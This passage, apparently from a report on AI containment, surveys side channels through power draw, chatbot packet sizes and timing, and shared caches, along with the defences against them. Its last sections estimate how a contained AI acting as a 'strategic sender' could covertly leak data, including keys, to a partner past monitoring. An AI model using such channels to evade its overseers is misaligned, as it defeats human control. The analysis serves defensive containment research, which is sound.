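| What the network had to identify | By guessing | Settings changed at random | Constant target | Random target |
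|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 11 programs | 9% | 94% | 62% | 14% |
| One of 4 videos | 25% | 72% | 90% | 24% |
| One of 7 web pages | 14% | 51% | 40% | 10% |

Even the 14% may overstate the leak. A network that was given only the random target curves, which contain no information about the program, still scored 12%, because it predicted a few programs more often than the others and some of those predictions were correct.

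Programs took 47% longer with the random target but drew 29% less power, so the total energy hardly changed. With the constant target, they took 124% longer and used roughly twice the energy. At the same 47% slowdown, a forecast that normally takes 40 minutes would take 59 and only just fit into the hour. Maya would also conceal the forecaster's finishing time. In one test, the power showed no noticeable change when a program ended after 121 seconds.

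Shao and colleagues found that Maya also stopped the signals they sent through the building's wiring. This is encouraging because the sender was signalling on purpose. But a strategic sender that knew about Maya could vary its power faster than the controller responds. The neural network did no better when it read the power every 2 milliseconds instead of every 20, but it was tested on programs that weren't sending deliberate signals and whose behaviour changes slowly. Pothukuchi and colleagues did not design Maya to stop microsecond-scale attacks, and say that stopping them would require special hardware that responds in about 10 nanoseconds.

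### Smoothing a data centre's power

Operators of AI data centres have recently begun to level their power use for a different reason. During training, thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100 GPU's power falls by about 80% almost instantly during this pause. Across a large cluster, the swings reach tens of megawatts. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) warn that these swings could damage generators if their frequency matches the natural frequency of a turbine shaft.

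Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia compare three ways to level power use. One is software that runs extra matrix multiplications whenever a GPU's activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it had to check each GPU's activity every millisecond, which took up many CPU cores.

Nvidia's GB200 has a built-in alternative that keeps a GPU's power above a chosen floor. In a simulation based on a real training run, a floor at 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. The feature also wears out with use. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says built-in smoothing on newer Nvidia racks lasts one to two years, depending on use, and is impractical in the long term. Choukse and colleagues consider the GB200's expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, though they say only real use will confirm this.

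The remaining option is a battery in each rack, which smooths the power without wasting energy but costs more to install. *EasyRider* describes a rack power supply that spreads a change lasting milliseconds over thirty seconds or more, without relying on software to measure the load.

Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe Meta's use of dummy work in a data centre with 83,000 GB200s. The power sensors were too slow to be used for switching dummy work on and off in time, so Meta's program runs constantly and can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. The program times its own instructions and reduces its load when they slow down, because a slowdown is taken as a sign that the real work needs the chip. Training slowed by less than 3%, and the team reports that the power pulses were "completely mitigated".

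These overheads are modest, and Babcock and colleagues would probably class the methods as medium containment. But the engineers were trying to protect the grid, and their standard for success was much less strict than secrecy requires. A grid operator might accept a load that still varies by several megawatts if it changes slowly and avoids certain frequencies. Meta's program also yields the chip whenever real work needs it, so a strategic sender could influence when it yields.

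*From Grid to Chip* (2026) treats software smoothing of power use as only a supplement, even for the grid, because software reacts too slowly to some electrical disturbances.

### How much variation remains

The GB200's power floor can't go above 90% of rated power, and short peaks can still reach at least 110%. Choukse and colleagues conclude that power can still vary by at least 20% of the rated level. If a utility allows a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts, the power floor can't meet that limit on its own.

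For a GPU rated at 1,200 watts, a 20% variation is 240 watts. If an observer's readings have random errors of about 1 watt, each reading could reveal up to 6.9 bits, by the same calculation as for random delays. If the GPU could vary by 960 watts, or 80% of its rating, each reading could reveal up to 8.9 bits. Cutting the variation to a quarter therefore removes only 2 bits per reading, because this is the strong-signal case of Shannon's formula. The smoothing would have to reduce the variation to about the size of the measurement errors before the capacity fell sharply.

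A battery reduces *B*, the bandwidth, because it smooths out fast changes in power use but leaves slow ones. If an observer could get one independent reading every thirty seconds, with up to 8.9 bits in each, the power line could still carry about 1,070 bits an hour. If the forecaster finished after twenty minutes, an observer would still see the power fall, only more gradually.

A battery that covers the whole hour would work much better. An H200 that draws 700 watts for forty minutes uses as much energy as a steady draw of 467 watts for an hour. The battery has to supply the difference while the chip is working, about 156 watt-hours, or roughly the capacity of two laptop batteries. A thousand such chips would need about two electric-car batteries.

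The charger must draw its 467 watts whatever the computer is doing. If it responded to the battery's charge, it would pass variations in the computer's power use on to the power line. When the forecaster stops early, a heater inside the box must use up the leftover energy so that every hour starts with the battery at the same level. The cooling water would still warm up sooner in some hours than in others, and the operators would need a tank large enough to even that out.

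Unlike Maya's controller, this arrangement doesn't have to react to the computer, so it has no delay for a sender to exploit. Apart from ordinary battery losses, it needs no more electricity than a forecast that uses its full forty minutes.

### Effects that nobody measured

The 1994 NSA test checks magnetic fields at four frequencies, electric fields at five and radio waves at four. Good results at 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz don't rule out leaks through a field that changes once a second or through floor vibration.

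A new way of analysing the readings can reveal more, even on a path that people already monitor. Gargiulo and Kulp found that a search for brief dips in power exposed their best disguise for AI training.

Babcock and colleagues mention speculation that an AI could use ordinary components as radios or choose calculations that trigger unknown physical effects, but they consider such attacks less pressing than ordinary software flaws. A metal cage would weaken the signal from an improvised radio as much as one from any other transmitter at the same frequency, because the metal acts on the wave regardless of what produced it. Nobody can say how many decibels of protection the cage would give against an effect that physicists haven't identified.

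## Evidence from language-model services in use

Commercial chatbots provide the main evidence on how well padding, batching and delay work in everyday use. Their replies cross the internet in encrypted packets, and anyone along the route, such as an internet provider or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi, can record each packet's size and arrival time. This setting differs from a boxed AI because the observer is an eavesdropper and the model isn't trying to signal. But providers have had to find defences that paying customers will tolerate.

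### Token lengths in encrypted packets

A chatbot writes one token at a time, and most services stream the reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Web encryption hides a packet's text but adds only a fixed number of bytes to its size. If each packet holds one token, an eavesdropper can subtract that number to get the token's length in characters.

*Whisper Leak* describes a 2024 attack in which Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn a series of token lengths, such as 4, 5, 3, 1, 6, into a plausible sentence with the same pattern. In many cases they could reconstruct the chatbot's reply. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with its own AI products, responded in March 2024 with a defence that Weiss's team had recommended. The defence adds a string of random length to every streamed token, so that an eavesdropper can't tell how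 much of a packet is filler.

### Recognising the topic

*Whisper Leak*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, aimed only to recognise the topic of a conversation, without reconstructing any text. The researchers asked 28 commercial models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 different phrasings and repeating each up to 100 times. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on packet sizes and the time between packets, and tested them on phrasings not used in training.

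The researchers scored each classifier on how well it found the money-laundering conversations without flagging others. A perfect classifier gets 100%, and they put random guessing at 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The lowest result was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. With Mistral Large, packet sizes alone gave a score of 100% and timing alone gave 64%. Timing was as useful as size when a service sent many tokens together. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, and timing alone still gave a score of 83%.

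The researchers also project that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. Their data can't establish this, because even a classifier that made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions could have a true error rate of about one in 3,900. At that rate, it would raise two or three false alarms for every 10,000 unrelated conversations, and only about 7% of the conversations it flagged would be about money laundering. Microsoft describes the figures as projections that depend on the volume and variety of its data.

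Traffic can also reveal which model is replying and what kind of task it is doing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models on their own servers. Using only encrypted traffic, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the kind of prompt, out of six, with 76.7% accuracy. They also recorded teams of AI agents and could identify which of ten kinds of task a team was doing up to 90.7% of the time. They could still detect the task from one agent's traffic alone. Their classifiers used 168 statistics, including bursts, idle periods and the order of packets, so a defence that changes only packet sizes leaves many of these clues intact.

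### What providers changed, and what still leaks

The Whisper Leak team began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" to its streamed replies and fills it with random text of varying length. Microsoft copied this, and Mistral has a similar field called "p".

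The team tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which had proved easy to attack and hard to protect. They measured random padding on Microsoft's live service and simulated the other two on recorded traffic from OpenAI.

| Defence | Classifier's score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets (the team gives no figure) |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
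| Injecting dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Microsoft says that its padding reduces the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. A score of 92.9% may be consistent with that claim, because a few percentage points matter a great deal when the topic is rare. In the team's earlier tests, the best classifier for Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4%. In the projection with 10,000 other conversations for each relevant one, when the classifier found a tenth of the relevant conversations, only 2.3% of those it flagged were relevant, or more than 40 false alarms for every success. This makes mass surveillance impractical, but it is less reassuring for someone whom an eavesdropper already suspects, because the topic may not be rare in that person's conversations.

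Batching worked better on most other models, where groups of five or more tokens removed most of the risk in simulation. Services that already batched their tokens were less well protected. Claude 3 Haiku sent about six at a time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 18, but the team projected that an eavesdropper could still find one in 20 relevant conversations on either service without false alarms. Batching adds little delay. At 50 tokens a second, the first token in a group of five waits 80 milliseconds for the other four.

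Sending output in larger batches would hide more, but it makes a chatbot feel slow. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute the weak batching used in practice to this delay. They examined seven common ways of building a chatbot application and found full defences in only one. Padding was rare outside the largest vendors because it requires changes to streaming software that most application developers can't make.

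In one attack, the attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and records many conversations along with their traffic. The attacker then finds the recordings most similar to a victim's traffic, has a language model write a conversation that would fit the packet sizes and timing, and refines the guess. On medical and legal applications, this recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. A reconstruction counts as successful at 50% similarity in meaning, so the attacker may learn what a patient asked about without learning the exact words.

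A fixed stream would stop all these attacks. Suppose a chatbot sends one packet of fixed size every 20 milliseconds until it has sent 4,096 packets, using filler whenever no token is ready. Every reply then produces the same 82 seconds of traffic. The user can read the answer as it arrives, without waiting for the filler to end. If an average reply has 400 tokens, the service sends about ten times as many packets as it needs. It also has to hide when the user asks the next question, since a quick follow-up suggests a short answer. Whisper Leak acknowledges that constant-rate traffic gives strong protection, but favors injecting extra packets because this never delays a token.

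Users who want more protection can turn streaming off, as Microsoft suggests. At 50 tokens a second, they would then wait 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer that would otherwise start to appear almost at once. Providers have settled for partial protection because few customers would accept that wait. It would not be a problem for the forecaster's operators, who need only one word an hour.

### Timing the whole reply

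Turning streaming off doesn't hide how long the model takes. Each token takes roughly the same time to generate, so the total time shows approximately how many tokens the model wrote. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, used this to identify the language a model was translating into. The same sentence needs more tokens in some languages than in others, because the software that splits text into tokens uses shorter fragments for languages that were rare in its training data. They identified the language with an average precision of 76% to 83%, depending on the model, using 50 timed translations and the lengths of the encrypted texts.

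Researchers timed GPT-4o over the internet while it sorted texts into two classes and explained each decision. Its explanations tended to be longer for one class than for the other, and the total response time revealed the class in 74.7% of cases. GPT-4o's time per token could vary by more than a factor of two as the load on OpenAI's servers changed. To correct for this, the researchers measured the current speed by sending their own requests at about the same time.

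The amount of padding needed depends on how much lengths normally vary. Tower, one of the translation models, uses about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages. Making every translation take as long as a Korean one would slow the service by 93% on average. The other two models would slow by about 13%, since their token counts are more alike across languages. The text also needs padding to hide its length, which would add an average of 67% for Tower and 108% for the others. These figures use average lengths for each language, so hiding an unusually long translation would take more padding.

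A simpler approach is to ask the model for a fixed length. The researchers changed their instruction from "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation", and gave the attacker the exact token count. On three tasks that leaked heavily, the attack's success rate with GPT-4o fell from 88.2% to 61.9%. With Gemma 2, a smaller model from Google, it rose slightly, from 79.3% to 80.3%. Even a model that is not using length to signal may not follow a length instruction closely enough, which is why Lampson wanted the supervisor to enforce the rules.

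### Mirage and the shared cache

The defences so far protect against somebody watching the connection. A shared cache reuses earlier work on the opening of a prompt, so it exposes a customer's prompts to other customers, who only need to time replies to their own requests.

*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all offered such caching in 2024 and kept the stored work for five minutes to several days. The researchers tried to guess other people's prompts on a medical question-answering system with a shared cache, and recovered the exact disease 62% of the time.

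The simplest defence gives every customer a separate cache, but this repeats work that customers could share. Yan and Zhang designed *Mirage* so that customers can still share a cache. As described earlier, it holds fast replies to suspicious guesses until about the 97th percentile of uncached reply times. This adds no work for the graphics processor, because the gateway applies the delay afterwards, when it sends the reply. The gateway delays every token of a reply by the same amount. If it delayed only the first token, the later ones would pile up and come out in a burst, which would reveal the delay.

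Yan and Zhang also tested drawing each cached reply's delay at random from the times of recent uncached replies, so that the two kinds would look alike. This added 10 milliseconds on average, compared with 35 for the 97th-percentile rule, but it leaked more information. A classifier given 20 replies per guess scored 0.67 against random draws and 0.53 against the percentile rule, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some cached replies still stood out as too fast because the uncached replies that an attacker provokes are slower than typical recent ones.

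*Mirage*'s guarantee limits the attacker's advantage, which is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the chance of giving the same answer when it isn't. If the system holds replies until the fraction *q* of uncached replies would have arrived, the advantage from one guess is at most

δ = (1 − *q*) + *e* + *s*.

Here *e* is the error in the system's estimate of uncached reply times, and *s* is the chance that a cached reply is too slow to meet the target. One guess also reveals at most δ bits. With *q* at 0.97, the first term is 0.03. Yan and Zhang estimate δ at about 0.06 from the classifier's score, so an attacker would need roughly 17 guesses to learn each bit.

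The guarantee holds only if the system recognises the opening as sensitive, counts all the guesses against it, and is already delaying replies. The gaps between later tokens must also reveal nothing beyond what the first token's arrival time reveals. When Yan and Zhang tested this last condition on a larger model, a classifier that used only those gaps scored 0.63. By their conversion, that would put δ at about 0.26, or four guesses per bit. Some of the excess may be chance, because they count a deviation in either direction as a success for the attacker. Still, 0.06 is only what one particular test detected.

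In tests, *Mirage* reduced the success rate of three published attacks from as much as 92% to 0.4% or less. It slowed ordinary public requests by no more than 1.5%. Separate caches raised the typical wait for a first token by about 45% on the largest model. For a sensitive prompt on a mid-sized model, a customer's first request took 150 milliseconds and a request during an attack took 418 milliseconds. On a heavily loaded server, *Mirage* could handle about 1.6 times as many requests as a system with separate caches.

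Honest customers fare worst when the system can't tell them apart. Many people asking different questions about one document then look like one attacker, and *Mirage* delayed 93% of their requests, slowing them from 25 milliseconds to 87. In a simulation, counting each customer's requests separately reduced the share delayed to zero.

### Where the saved time goes

*Mirage* hides the time saved on a cached reply from the person who sent the request, but the processor still finishes early and starts on the next request sooner. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, show how an attacker can exploit this:

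1. The attacker sends a batch of short requests, then a guess at somebody else's text, then another batch of short requests.
2. The server works through the queue in steps, each with room for a fixed amount of text.
3. If the guessed text is in the cache, it takes up less room, and the requests behind it move forward in the queue.
4. The attacker counts how many steps the short requests took, and ignores the reply to the guess.

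When the server could skip 1,024 tokens, each of the 16 requests waiting behind the guess got the full saving and finished about 68 milliseconds earlier. With realistic traffic from other customers, on a server running at up to half its capacity, one guess gave the attacker an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

Sun and Xiao did not test *Mirage*, but they argue that even perfectly disguising the guessed request would leave this signal. *Mirage* delays replies only to requests that begin with the opening an attacker is probing, so replies to the short requests, which contain unrelated text, would probably arrive at normal speed. Adding random delays to every reply would work only if the delays were 9 to 16 times as long as the time saved, which in their tests meant an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply.

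Sun and Xiao also prove that if a customer can benefit from text that other people have stored, the customer can detect that benefit and so learn something about those people. If nothing may leak, only the provider can gain from the sharing, for example by using less electricity. They therefore recommend separate caches for groups that don't trust each other. Commercial services already limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account, which makes them somewhat slower.

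### What a strategic sender could still do

The attacks on chatbot traffic also apply to a strategic sender, which can convey at least as much through a leak as an honest model reveals. The test results for defences are harder to apply, because most tests measured how often a classifier failed on ordinary replies, and a strategic sender can choose replies that are easy to tell apart.

Suppose an AI signals to a partner by choosing tokens of particular lengths, from 1 to 16 characters. Sixteen possible lengths carry 4 bits per token. If the service sends five tokens at a time, the partner sees only their total length, which has 76 possible values and carries about 6.2 bits per group. If the service instead adds between 0 and 31 random characters to each token, a packet can have 47 sizes, but each token length can produce 32 of them with equal probability. The signal can then carry at most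 log₂(47/32), or about 0.55, bits per token.

| What each packet contains | Bits in the packet sizes of one reply, at most |
|---|---|
| One token | 800 |
| Five tokens | 250 |
| One token and up to 31 characters of random filler | 111 |
| One token, padded to 16 characters | 0 |

With random filler, a sender that used only the shortest and longest tokens could get about 94 bits through per reply, so a 512-bit key would take six replies. Text made only of such tokens would look very strange, so a sender that also had to write sensibly would send less. Dummy packets would slow it down further, but a suitable code can correct for them, as it can for other noise. Only the fixed size removes the signal, and the operators would still have to fix the number and timing of packets.

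Sun and Xiao's finding also applies to a strategic sender, but *Mirage*'s guarantee does not. If a strategic forecaster shared a processor with other programs, the next programs in the queue would start earlier whenever the forecaster stopped early, even if an hourly buffer held its answer. To prevent this, the operators would have to leave the processor idle or busy with dummy work until the end of the hour.

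Random filler also doesn't protect the person reading the reply. The chatbot's software removes it before showing the text, and the words still appear at the pace the service sends them. An AI that could pause before a particular word might make a confident answer look hesitant. To prevent this, the service would have to show the text at a fixed pace or all at once.
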